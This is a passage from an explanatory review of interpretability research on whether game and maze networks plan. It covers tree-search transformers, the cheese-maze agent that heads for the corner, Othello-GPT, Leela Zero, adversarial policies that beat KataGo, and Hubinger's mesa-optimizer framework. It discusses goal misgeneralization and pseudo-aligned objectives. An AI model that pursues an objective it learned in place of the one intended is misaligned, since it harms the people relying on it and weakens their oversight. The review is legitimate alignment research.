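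The text lists each edge as a pair of tokens, parent first. The head in layer 1 copies the parent's name to the child's token, so that the token for F also contains "my parent is C". It also copies the goal to the last token of the text, where the transformer will make its prediction. In each later layer, a *deduction head* looks up the node most recently written there, finds its parent, and adds the parent to the same place:

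| Layer | Node added at the last token |
|---|---|
| 1 | G |
| 2 | F |
| 3 | C |
| 4 | A |

The climb has reached A, where the path currently ends. The node just below A is C, so the transformer outputs C, adds it to the text, and repeats the climb from G to find the next node.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested each step. A probe could read the complete edge from the child's token almost perfectly after layer 1 (F1 of 1.00) but not before it (0.11). To test the climb, they used *causal scrubbing*, which replaces an activation with one from another input that should contain the same information if the hypothesis is right. In their account, the layer 3 head writes the node two edges above the goal, so they replaced its output with its output on a different tree that had the same node in that position. They did the equivalent for the other layers. The transformer kept close to 100% of its performance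 on paths of up to five edges. This test is stricter than ordinary patching because performance would drop if the transformer needed any other information in the heads' output.

A single climb can cover at most five edges, because layer 1 prepares the edges and each of the other five layers can climb only one. For longer paths, the transformer runs several climbs at once. It uses tokens that are no longer needed, such as commas, as working memory, and starts a climb from a different node in each of these *register tokens*. Later layers join the resulting pieces of the path.

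If the path runs from the root, P0, to the goal, P7, the climb from the goal reaches P4 by layer 4. A register token that started at P4 would reach P1 by the same layer. The last two layers can then match the two pieces of the path at P4 and copy the second one over, which gives the transformer the answer, P1, without climbing all seven edges in sequence.

A probe recovered the predicted pieces from the register tokens with an F1 score of 92.8. Replacing the contents of these tokens had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, almost none at five edges, and a significant effect at greater distances. The transformer evidently uses the stored pieces only when the path is long enough to require them.

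The model also has a cruder fallback. The last two heads raise the scores of the current node's children that have children of their own. For each edge, the heads raise the parent node's score and lower the child's, but they skip edges that start at the current node. The current node's children therefore escape the reduction, and those with children of their own get an increase. At A in the small tree, both B and C would gain because each has a child. The rule avoids immediate dead ends without working out where the goal is. It works fairly well on long paths, because a tree of 16 nodes with one long path has few other branches.

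Within its depth limit, the transformer carries out a recognizable algorithm and stores the path from the goal back to its current position. It therefore has a plan and, in the sense used in this literature, also looks ahead. But it doesn't have to choose between routes, because the path up from a leaf never branches. The Sokoban network, which extends routes from both ends, has to deal with forks and obstacles that are absent when a tree is traced from the goal. Brinkmann and colleagues trained the transformer on shuffled edge lists but traced the mechanism only for lists that run from the leaves up to the root. In preliminary checks of other orders, they saw only small differences.

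### Searching larger graphs

In a general graph, many edges can lead into the same node, so tracing edges backward from the goal may branch as well. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) examines what small transformers learn when they must determine which nodes of a graph are connected. With the right training data, they learn to keep, for each node, a set of other nodes reachable from it. Each layer expands all the sets in parallel.

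Merging sets is much faster than climbing one edge per layer, as Brinkmann and colleagues' deduction heads do. If A's set contains C and C's set contains G, one merge adds G to A's set. If every set initially covers one step, it can cover two steps after one merge, then four, then eight. The number of nodes a transformer can search this way grows exponentially with the number of layers.

The transformers had more difficulty learning the task as the graphs grew. Neither adding parameters nor letting the transformer write out its search step by step solved this problem. The researchers conclude that making models larger is unlikely to give them robust search abilities.

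Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trace at least some failures to the training data. They proved that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can determine connectivity in graphs with a diameter of up to 3^*L*, where the diameter is the greatest distance between two connected nodes. Two layers can handle a diameter of up to 9, and three layers up to 27. The method is equivalent to multiplying the graph's table of edges by itself, which reveals increasingly distant connections.

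The training examples determine whether the transformer learns this method. Graphs within the limit push the weights towards the algorithm, while graphs beyond it, which the transformer cannot solve exactly, push them towards a shortcut based on how many edges each node has. Nodes with many edges are more likely to be connected to any given node, so the shortcut is often right. When Ye and colleagues restricted the training data to graphs within the limit, both the simplified transformer and a standard one learned the exact algorithm.

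This result qualifies the 2024 paper's pessimistic conclusion but does not refute it. It explains how training on problems that are too hard can prevent a transformer from learning a method it could have used on easier ones. The limit remains, and solving larger graphs still requires more layers, though only about one more each time the distance triples.

In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), the transformer has to remember the graph instead of reading it from the prompt, because each connection is a separate training example. Whether it succeeds depends on the graph's structure. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that even a one-layer transformer can trace a path through a tree from goal to root if it writes out the intermediate steps, one node at a time. To give the path from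 root to goal, it first writes the path from goal to root and then reverses it.

These papers use "search" in the common computer science sense of exploring a graph to find which nodes are reachable. This doesn't meet Taufeeque and colleagues' stricter definition, because a set of reachable nodes covers many possible routes at once but doesn't rank them. The findings are relevant to planning mainly because they show what a fixed number of layers can compute and how easily a network learns a shortcut instead of an algorithm.

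### The agent that went to the corner

An agent can also learn to navigate well but head for the wrong place. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran a kind of experiment that Hubinger had suggested. They trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. Going to the cheese and going to the corner had earned the same reward in training, so nothing had forced the agent to learn to go to the cheese.

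Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*. An agent that blunders into walls in a new maze has lost its capabilities. This one keeps them and uses them for something other than what its training rewarded. To make the distinction precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path τ. One, *p*_agt(τ), is the path's probability if the agent is pursuing some reward, averaged over possible rewards. The other, *p*_dev(τ), is its probability under policies that don't optimize anything. The agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment while

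*p*_agt(τ) > *p*_dev(τ)

on average. This definition uses only behaviour, so an agent can meet it without representing a goal at all.

More varied training reduces the error. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, agents found it more often in new places, although location still influenced them until the region was quite large. In a related game, where a coin normally lies at the right-hand end of the level, placing it at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the error. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) later rebuilt the cheese task with simpler mazes to study how to prevent the error.

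In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked inside one of these agents, a convolutional network with 3.5 million parameters. During training, the cheese had been somewhere in the top right 5×5 squares. They collected 5,239 runs in mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate at what they call the *decision square*. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so it had learned two competing tendencies.

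Three distances predicted, with 82.4% accuracy, which tendency the agent would follow: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the walking distance from the decision square to the cheese. The straight-line distance from the decision square mattered even after controlling for the walking distance. If the agent chose its target by working out the length of each route, its choice should depend only on walking distance, but it seems to depend partly on how close the cheese looks.

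Mini and colleagues examined 128 channels about halfway through the network and found 11 that are active at the cheese's location. To test whether the agent uses them, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. If the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the agent's preferred action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. If the cheese was in the same place, the action changed in 11%. The channels therefore influence the agent mainly through the location of the cheese, though they also carry some other information.

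The researchers could also steer the agent by setting one activation in one of these channels, out of 32,768 at that depth, to a large positive value. The agent then often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. It did so most readily for places near its usual path to the top right.

To compare methods, the researchers measured the probability that the agent would take the direct path to each square, averaged over the steps so that long paths would not score lower just for their length. In 13×13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited the one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the actual cheese scored higher still, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

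Mini and colleagues also tried to change the agent's tendencies to seek the cheese and the top-right corner. They ran the network on a maze with and without cheese and took the difference between the two sets of activations. Subtracting this difference from the activations during play made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding an extra copy of it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the corner drew the agent further into the top right, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away.

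These experiments show that the agent's goal generalized wrongly and that an experimenter can partly redirect it, but they do not show that the agent searches. The edits change where the agent is heading, whereas planning concerns how it chooses the corridors that lead there, and Mini and colleagues did not look for a representation of the route. The agent receives a new picture at every step, so it might follow learned rules about walls and directions, eliminate dead ends within a single pass, or represent its future moves. Changing the target would redirect it in all three cases. The location in these channels therefore cannot yet be called a mesa-objective, which requires a search that uses it.

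The Sokoban methods would suit the missing experiment. A researcher could train probes to predict which squares the agent will visit, then edit the agent's activations to encode a false cheese location and check whether the probes detect a route to it before the agent's first step. The researcher could then test whether the agent depends on that route by blocking part of it in the activations without changing the false cheese location.

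## Othello and Go: tracking the board versus reading ahead

The maze transformers had to assemble a map from a list of connections. Othello-GPT similarly has to reconstruct the board from a list of moves. It is the best-known example of a game network with a "world model", but that world model represents the current position, so it is not evidence of planning.

Othello starts with four discs in the middle of an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. The player with more discs at the end wins. Because discs keep changing colour, a list of moves shows which squares are occupied but not who owns them.

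### A board recovered from a list of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in Othello from the moves so far, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 games between human championship players. The top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases for the version trained on random games and 5.17% for the one trained on championship games, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorized games cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed all games with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the random training set.

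They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares. Slightly larger, nonlinear probes got the error rate down to 1.7% on the network trained on random games and 9.4% on the one trained on championship games. On a network with random weights, their error rate was never lower than about 25%.

To check whether the network uses this information, the researchers altered its activations until the probe classified one disc as a different colour. They then compared the *N* legal moves on the altered board with the network's top *N* predictions, counting both the legal moves it missed and the illegal moves it included. The average was 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. It was even lower, at 0.06, for altered boards that no legal game could produce. The network therefore computes legal moves from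 its representation of the board, even for boards that could not have appeared in its training data.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why the linear probes had failed. The network stores each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, the distinction that the rules for legal moves depend on. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or "yours" and white is to move, and a linear probe cannot compute this either-or combination. When they changed the labels to mine, yours and empty, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy. Adding a probe's direction to the activations also changed the predictions as intended, with 0.10 errors compared with a baseline of 2.72. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, reported that the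 linear probe works even on a one-layer version of the network.

Some of this accuracy is easy to achieve. Nanda and colleagues' linear probe was already 90.9% accurate at the first layer they tested, and a probe can get many squares right just from which player placed the disc there. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore uses a board on which no disc ever changes colour as a baseline, and counts only accuracy above it as evidence that the network computes the flips. By this stricter test, the evidence for a world model is strongest for the mine-and-yours labels.

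### Why legal moves require no look-ahead

In a game of random moves, the next move depends only on the present position. If the position has *K* legal moves, the best possible prediction is

P(*m*) = 1/*K* if *m* is legal, and 0 otherwise.

A network that worked out where each move leads could not improve on this, so training gives it no reason to learn to look ahead. (Li and colleagues describe their random games as a uniform sample of the leaves of the game tree. Taken literally, this would favour moves with more possible continuations, and estimating their number would be a form of look-ahead. But later papers describe the moves themselves as uniformly random, which is what the formula assumes.)

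The term "world model" adds to the confusion. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) points out that interpretability researchers use it for any representation from which one can reconstruct the current state. In reinforcement learning, it means a model that predicts the results of actions, which is what a planner needs. Othello-GPT has to compute how past moves changed the board, but nobody has shown that it applies the same computation to moves that have not been played.

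As Jenner and colleagues note, Leela Chess Zero's network receives the board as input, so the evidence that it looks ahead concerns a separate question from whether a network tracks the board.

### Many local rules

A network could track the board accurately by using a compact procedure that replays the game, or by combining many rules of thumb. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, favour the second explanation. Under one rule they describe, if a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to that player. The rule gives the wrong result if one of the discs in between already had the wrong colour for a capture, and later layers then have to correct the error.

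The network also chooses legal moves by local rules. There are 1,036 patterns of discs in a line that make a move on a particular square legal. The researchers found 610 neurons that detect groups of these patterns almost perfectly, with F1 scores above 0.99. Ablating such a neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only 1.5% on average, so each move's probability must depend on many neurons.

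Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search for rule-based neurons by fitting a small decision tree to each neuron. The trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 fairly well. The researchers then ablated the neurons for one pattern that makes a move legal, and compared positions containing that pattern with positions where a different pattern makes the same move legal. Their abstract reports five to ten times as much damage in the first group, a ratio based on how often moves outside the centre of the board lost nearly all of their probability. The average fall in probability was only twice as large, 6.2 percentage points compared with 3.1. The network does use these rules, but they are only part of the mechanism. Singh and colleagues also mention Maar's *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025),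 which identifies circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next without following such rules.

A reader's comment on the 2024 post explains why a transformer might have little alternative to local rules. To replay the game, the network would need the complete board from the previous move to compute the present one. But that board is only complete in a late layer, and each layer can use only what earlier layers produced. With up to 60 moves and eight layers, the network can't work through the game in sequence. The recurrent Sokoban agent doesn't have this limitation. Another commenter notes that a fast circuit for adding numbers would also look like many unrelated local checks, even though it implements a single algorithm. So the local rules show that the network doesn't replay the game, but they don't rule out a systematic method that runs in parallel.

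### How coherent the board is

Choosing legal moves is a weak test of whether a network tracks the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. A network that picks a column at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

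"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposes a stricter test. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that tracks the board should then accept the same continuations. It should also distinguish boards that differ. Othello-GPT passes when trained on random games but fails when trained on championship games. The championship version may predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board. If an experimenter replaces even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of the resulting games contain illegal moves. Human experts play a narrow range of positions, so this version may have learned which moves usually follow which, and may track the board less reliably.

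Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what networks carry over to new tasks. They assigned each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained a network further on a few examples, and checked how it labelled the rest. A network that relied on the board would give the same label to different move orders that lead to the same board, and would usually treat different boards as distinct. The Othello networks tended to group boards that have the same legal next moves. Their original training required them to distinguish only the legal next moves, but this grouping would be a poor basis for planning, since two boards with the same legal moves now can have different ones two turns later.

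More recent results on the version trained on random games are mostly favourable. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that it predicts a legal move in 99.94% of positions, and in 98.67% of positions after a player has had to pass. The list of moves doesn't mark passes, so the network has to infer them. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability the network gives to illegal moves, instead of checking only its top choice. The total is low early in the game but rises to 7.1% by move 58.

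Chawla and colleagues trained single networks on mixtures of Othello and variants with different rules, including one in which only the two outermost trapped discs change colour. Probes trained on one game could steer a network's predictions in another almost as well as probes trained on that second game, and a mechanism in the middle layers determined which rules the network applied. Each network therefore used largely the same board representation across games, though that representation still describes only the current position.

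### Networks trained to win at Othello

The version trained on championship games is the closest of these networks to a strategic player, because it learned from people who were trying to win. Li and colleagues changed each version's internal representation of one square at a time and measured how much this affected its preferred move. In the random-game version, almost only the squares that make the move legal mattered. In the championship version, many others mattered too, which the researchers attribute to the complex, board-wide features that expert moves depend on. But heuristics about corners and edges would also depend on distant squares, and the experiment did not look for representations of future moves.

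No study appears to have tested whether a network trained to win at Othello, as Leela was at chess, looks ahead; searches turn up only the work on chess. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the Othello experiments to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, but they too asked whether the models learn the board's layout.

### Ladders in Leela Zero

In Go, a tactic called the *ladder* seems to require reading ahead. Players place stones on a 19×19 grid and capture a connected group by filling its last *liberty*, an empty point next to it. In a ladder, the attacker leaves a group with one liberty. The defender extends the group to gain a second, the attacker takes one away, and this repeats, forming a staircase of stones across the board. At the edge, the defender runs out of room and loses the group. But if one of the defender's stones already lies on the path, the group connects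 to it and escapes, so the attacker should check for such a *ladder breaker* before continuing.

A ladder can last for dozens of moves, but the moves are forced, so there is only one line to follow. Someone who knows the pattern can instead look along the diagonal for a stone. Many Go programs, from the original AlphaGo to KataGo, handle ladders with a separate, hand-written routine. Leela Zero, a Go program that copies the design of AlphaGo Zero, has no such routine. Its network learned from the results of Monte Carlo tree search, as Leela's chess network did.

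Haoxing Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, studied this network without its search program, using 50 pairs of positions that differed only in whether they contained a ladder breaker. The network gave the move continuing the ladder a typical probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. It can therefore judge simple ladders in a single pass. But Du used only two starting lengths, because the network judged shorter and longer ladders much worse. Players rarely play ladders out, so long ones would be rare in the training games. A general procedure for following ladders should not depend on their length in this way.

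Du then patched activations from the position with a breaker into the run without one. The network has 40 blocks with 256 channels each. Patching only channel 118 in the first five blocks produced 79.9% of the change in log probability that a real breaker causes, enough to lower the probability from 39.7% to about 6%. This patch replaced only 1,805 numbers. The next most important channel accounted for 15.7% of the change.

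The timing makes it unlikely that the network plays the ladder out at this stage. Information moves at most two points per block, so in Du's example it needs at least four blocks to travel from the breaker to the ladder. The channel distinguishes the two positions almost as soon as that information could arrive. Playing out a ladder that crosses seven points diagonally takes about 28 moves, counting both players, but five blocks contain only ten successive convolutions.

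The channel also responds when there is no ladder. When Du moved one of the attacker's stones so that the ladder disappeared, the network's choice of move changed completely, but the activations in channel 118 stayed almost the same. So the channel seems to indicate a stone in a certain direction, and other parts of the network must determine whether that matters. Ladders running in other directions appear to have their own similar channels. These results fit looking along the diagonal better than reading the sequence.

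The case against look-ahead is incomplete, because Du did not test whether the points along the ladder's path represent future moves, a test that Jenner and colleagues ran for chess. The origin of the channel's signal is also largely unexplained. Du traced it to 154 combinations of block and channel, but these recovered only about 40% of the signal's effect.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

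If strong Go networks rely on learned shortcuts, those shortcuts may fail badly in some positions. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found such positions by training an opponent to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. In their most effective strategy, the *cyclic attack*, KataGo ends up with a large ring-shaped group of stones, which the attacker surrounds and captures while KataGo still treats it as safe.

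KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. The original attack mostly stopped working, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it beat the updated networks too. The developer added more positions in February 2024. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues trained another cyclic attack that won more than half its games against the May 2024 network. They also tested three defences, and none withstood newly trained attackers. In the table, *visits* are the positions that KataGo's search program examines before each move.

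| KataGo network | Visits | Attack | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the defence | 1 | Original | 1,048 of 1,048 |
| Before the defence | 4,096 | Original | 973 of 1,000 |
| May 2023, after the defence | 1 | Original | 118 of 2,000 |
| May 2023, after the defence | 600 | Original | 0 of 400 |
| May 2024, after more training | 65,536 | New | 56% |

The likely cause is that the networks misjudge whether the ring can be captured. In the discussion under Du's post, an expert Go player suggests that they miscount *eyes*, the enclosed empty points that protect a group. A group with two eyes is normally safe. If a network passes a partial count from stone to stone, the count can go all the way round a ring and be added again, so the network counts eyes the group doesn't have. The local rule of the maze network that filled dead ends also failed on loops. Nobody has confirmed the Go explanation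 inside a network, but the commenter saw the same misjudgement in all four independently trained programs he tried.

The attacks show that superhuman results in ordinary games can depend on a procedure that is wrong in unusual ones, but they don't show that KataGo's network never looks ahead. At 4,096 visits, a program outside the network was searching ahead, and KataGo still lost 97% of its games. The search uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches, so it repeats the network's mistake unless it reads as far as the capture. A network that looked ahead internally and then misjudged the resulting positions could fail in the same way. Poor results on unfamiliar positions, such as those of the chess transformer on boards crowded with extra pieces, are therefore weaker evidence against internal look-ahead than they first appear.

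## Do these networks qualify as mesa-optimizers?

A mesa-optimizer searches among options and uses an objective represented inside it to choose between them. A network that plans without having an objective of its own is not a mesa-optimizer, and the Sokoban agent may be such a network. A network that pursues the wrong goal without planning does not qualify either, and the agent that went to the corner instead of the cheese may be an example.

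### The definition

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of options, such as outputs, policies or plans, for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. Training fits this definition, because it searches through possible weights for ones that score well. Hubinger and colleagues call training the *base optimizer* and the criterion it uses the *base objective*. If training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, that network is a mesa-optimizer, and its own criterion is the *mesa-objective*. (They use the Greek *mesa* for "below", as the opposite of *meta*.)

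In Sokoban, the base objective is the expected reward, which programmers specify. Nobody chooses a mesa-objective. If the network has one, it is whatever objective happened to produce good play in training. Hubinger and colleagues express the relationship as

θ\* = argmax over θ of E[*O*_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[*O*_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the weights and π for a policy, and the formula assumes for simplicity that the network finds the best policy for its own objective, *O*_mesa. Training selects the weights whose policy scores best on *O*_base. *O*_mesa affects this selection only through the policy, so training does not favor one mesa-objective over another if both lead to equally good play during training.

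"Risks from Learned Optimization" distinguishes the mesa-objective from the *behavioural objective*, the objective an ideal observer would infer from what the system does. Everything has a behavioural objective, even a bottle cap, whose objective could be "behave like a bottle cap". Inferring a goal from a network's play therefore doesn't show that the network contains a mesa-objective.

The definition of a mesa-optimizer is stricter than the definition of search used by Taufeeque and colleagues, which requires selecting the plan with the highest value but doesn't specify where the value comes from. A chess network might compare lines of play using hundreds of learned rules about material and king safety. Jenner points out in a post about his and his colleagues' work that Leela could search in this way without representing the objective of winning anywhere. It would then be searching without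 being a mesa-optimizer in the full sense.

It is unclear how explicit the objective has to be. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger called optimization "notoriously difficult to define" and his paper's definition "very mechanistic". The paper acknowledges that no general, precise definition of an optimizer exists, and that this would make it hard to decide whether a given network is one.

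### How the two objectives can differ

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, an agent earns the same reward whether its objective is to reach doors or to reach red things. If the doors are later blue and other objects are red, an agent with the objective of reaching red things will navigate competently to those objects instead of the doors. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer *pseudo-aligned* if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not reliably elsewhere, and *robustly aligned* if the two agree across environments.

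They describe several ways for pseudo-alignment to arise. In *proxy alignment*, the network pursues something that correlated with the base objective in training. For example, a cleaning robot might try to maximize the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner, which works well until it starts vacuuming soil out of a potted plant. In *approximate alignment*, the network cannot represent the base objective exactly and ends up with a slightly different one.

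In *suboptimality alignment*, the network has the wrong objective, but a limitation in how it pursues that objective makes it behave well. Suppose a robot aims to minimize the amount of stuff in existence and mistakenly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. It will clean diligently until it learns otherwise, so improving its reasoning would make its behaviour worse.

### What should favour mesa-optimization

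Hubinger and colleagues expected search to pay off most in varied environments. In their toy model, an environment contains *N* situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has *P* bits of optimization to spend, where one bit halves the set of policies under consideration. It can spend them on ready-made rules for particular situations, or it can spend *f*(*x*) of them on building a network that does *x* bits of optimization by itself in any situation it meets. Training then favours the *x* that maximizes

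(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

Suppose *P* is 1,000, each bit of internal optimization takes 10 bits to build, and the network has enough computing power for at most 50 bits of it. With five situations, ready-made rules alone give 200 bits per situation, while a network with 50 bits of internal optimization gets 150. With 100 situations, the rules give 10 bits and the network with internal optimization gets 55. In this example, internal optimization becomes worthwhile once there are more than ten situations.

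The model's weakest assumption for board games is that every situation needs a completely different policy. A rule such as "never push a box into a corner without a target" holds in every Sokoban level, and a knight fork works in many chess positions. Training one such heuristic can therefore improve play in many positions at once, which makes heuristics more competitive than the formula implies. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes many questionable simplifications.

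They also expected a preference for simple networks to favour mesa-optimizers, because a short search procedure can replace a long list of rules. Memory should favour them too, by giving the network more time to finish its computations. A limit on computing time should make them less likely, since rules worked out during training are quick to apply. A search program outside the network should reduce the benefit of learning to search inside it.

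The cases fit these expectations loosely. The strongest candidate, the Sokoban agent, has memory and faces a new level each time. But a ResNet without memory also represented plans in Sokoban, so memory can't be essential for planning. Leela has to answer in one pass, which should favour heuristics. Its training both discourages and encourages internal search, since a search program supports the network during self-play but also supplies the answers the network learns to reproduce. None of these studies varied the conditions one by one to see when search appears.

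Mazes are a sharper test of the argument from simplicity. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that even training on a single long maze might produce a mesa-optimizer, because a general path-finding procedure can be shorter than a list of turns. The recurrent maze networks did learn a compact procedure that extends to much larger mazes, but it works roughly by filling in dead ends, without comparing routes. A preference for short programs can therefore favour a general procedure that is not an optimizer.

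Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network trained to play chess well by a standard form of reinforcement learning would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Leela's network plays well in a single pass, and the evidence from its internals supports look-ahead along one line of play, and probably a second, which is far less than a tree. Leela does not test the prediction directly, because it learned from a search program's output.

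### The cases compared

The table shows what researchers have demonstrated for each network. "Not shown" means that no experiment has established it, not that it is absent.

| Network | Learned from | Plan represented | Plan used | Several candidates | Candidates evaluated | Objective represented | Objective differs from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban agent (DRC) | Reward | Yes | Yes | Yes, in test levels | For feasibility | Not separately from visible targets | Not shown |
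| Leela, chess | Search and game results | Some future moves | Probably, in selected puzzles | Probably | For whether a line works | Not shown | Not shown |
| Recurrent maze networks | Solved mazes | Yes, as the output | The plan is the output | Not shown | Not shown | Endpoints are in the input | Not shown |
| Tree transformer | Solved trees | Yes | Yes | No | No | Goal is in the input | Not shown |
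| Cheese-maze agents | Reward | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Location of the cheese | Yes, in behaviour |
| Othello-GPT | Lists of moves | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Leela Zero, Go | Search results | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

No row of the table describes a network that has been shown both to choose between plans by their value and to represent an objective that it uses to make that choice. The published evidence therefore doesn't establish that any of these networks is a mesa-optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' full sense.

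In Sokoban, the targets are visible in every picture the agent receives, so the channels that mark them hold information about the board, like the positions of the walls. The agent also has to treat targets as places for boxes, but that tendency may exist only in the weights that start routes at the targets. If such a tendency counted as an explicit objective, almost any network that responds usefully to its input would have one.

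The agent's play does not show what objective it might have either. An agent whose objective is to cover every target would make much the same moves as one whose objective is to end the level as soon as possible. Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar case, in which pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later. An agent whose objective is to turn on the lamp behaves identically to one whose objective is to press the button, so selecting agents by their behaviour cannot distinguish between them.

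Both the Sokoban agent and Leela estimate how well the game will go, and this value output is an obvious place to look for an objective. The Sokoban agent computes its estimate from the last layer's hidden state, alongside its choice of action, after the plan for that step has formed. Taufeeque and colleagues think this output probably counts the active squares in the path channels. If so, the agent derives the value from the plan and does not use it to select the plan.

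Leela's value output has a similar problem. In nearly all the forgotten puzzles, it favoured the correct move once that move had been played, so Leela did not choose its move by comparing the values of the resulting positions.

Researchers redirected the agent by editing channels that encode the location of the cheese, which is the goal the designers intended. The pull towards the top right corner leads the agents astray, and nobody has found a comparable channel for it. The experiments therefore located a representation of the intended goal in an agent that also pursues an unintended one, but they did not show that a search uses either goal.

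### The claim that the Sokoban agent is a mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, saying their work on the Sokoban network answers "in the affirmative" whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. The word "agentic" distinguishes their claim from an earlier one about transformers that fit a linear regression to examples in their input, where no agent acts in an environment. They base their claim on the network's planning process and on the activations in its path channels, which they call its learned value function.

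They also argue that this value function differs "in benign ways" from the training reward, in that the strength of the arrows does not reflect the penalty for each step.

The activations work partly like a score, since the more strongly activated direction wins when two conflict. But which of two routes won could depend on how close to the target the researchers had already drawn each one. An objective should give the same route the same score however the network came to build it, so these activations seem to reflect how complete a route is at least as much as how good it is.

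The claim that the network's objective differs from its reward depends on which part of the network one counts as the objective. If the objective is the strength of the arrows, it does not depend on route length, and the agent takes short routes only because its search happens to complete them first. That would be a mild case of suboptimality alignment. One could equally count the preference for routes that connect early as part of the objective, and then the network indirectly optimises something close to its reward. No experiment supports one description over the other, because the same weights extend the routes and determine how strong they become.

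The network therefore partly satisfies the search half of the definition, and it satisfies the objective half only on a generous reading. Bush and colleagues claim less about their own Sokoban agent. They say its changing routes suggest an algorithm that evaluates plans, but they do not attribute an objective to it.

### Finding a planner's goal and changing it

The dispute matters because researchers hope to understand and modify any mesa-optimizers they find. Taufeeque and several of his colleagues work at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization. In a summary for general readers, the team describes the Sokoban research as a first step towards detecting mesa-optimizers automatically, understanding their goals, and modifying those goals or the planning itself.

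Editing the goal would be more effective than editing the plan, because an agent that keeps replanning, as the Sokoban agent does, will undo most changes to its plan but would use an edited goal in every new plan.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, developed this idea in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). He expects capable systems to learn *general-purpose search*, a procedure that takes almost any goal and returns a plan for achieving it. If researchers could find that procedure and its goal input, they could replace the goal with one of their own. Wentworth calls this retargeting the search.

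The parts a mesa-optimizer would need are spread across different game networks. The tree transformer comes closest to having a replaceable goal. It stores the goal in a token, and writing a different node into that token should make it produce a path to the new node. But the goal comes from the prompt, and the transformer only ever follows a single route up the tree, so it is not an optimizer even though it can be retargeted.

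In the Sokoban agent, the analogous edit would mark an empty floor square as a target in the channels that hold target positions. If the agent then planned a route for a box to that square on many levels, researchers would have found a slot that specifies where boxes should go. They still could not use it to make the agent keep boxes apart or trap itself in a corner, because the weights that extend routes are specialized for taking boxes to targets. Wentworth's proposal needs a much more flexible procedure than this.

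Jenner considered his own team's results for this use and called them "only mildly useful for AI safety". He had not expected to find a compact representation of an objective in Leela. The team did not look for a retargetable search, but he thinks it quite unlikely that Leela contains one. He also doubts that a vague, high-level description of a network's algorithm would help much with safety. Researchers who need to find a particular dangerous component might be able to locate it with probes, without understanding the whole algorithm.

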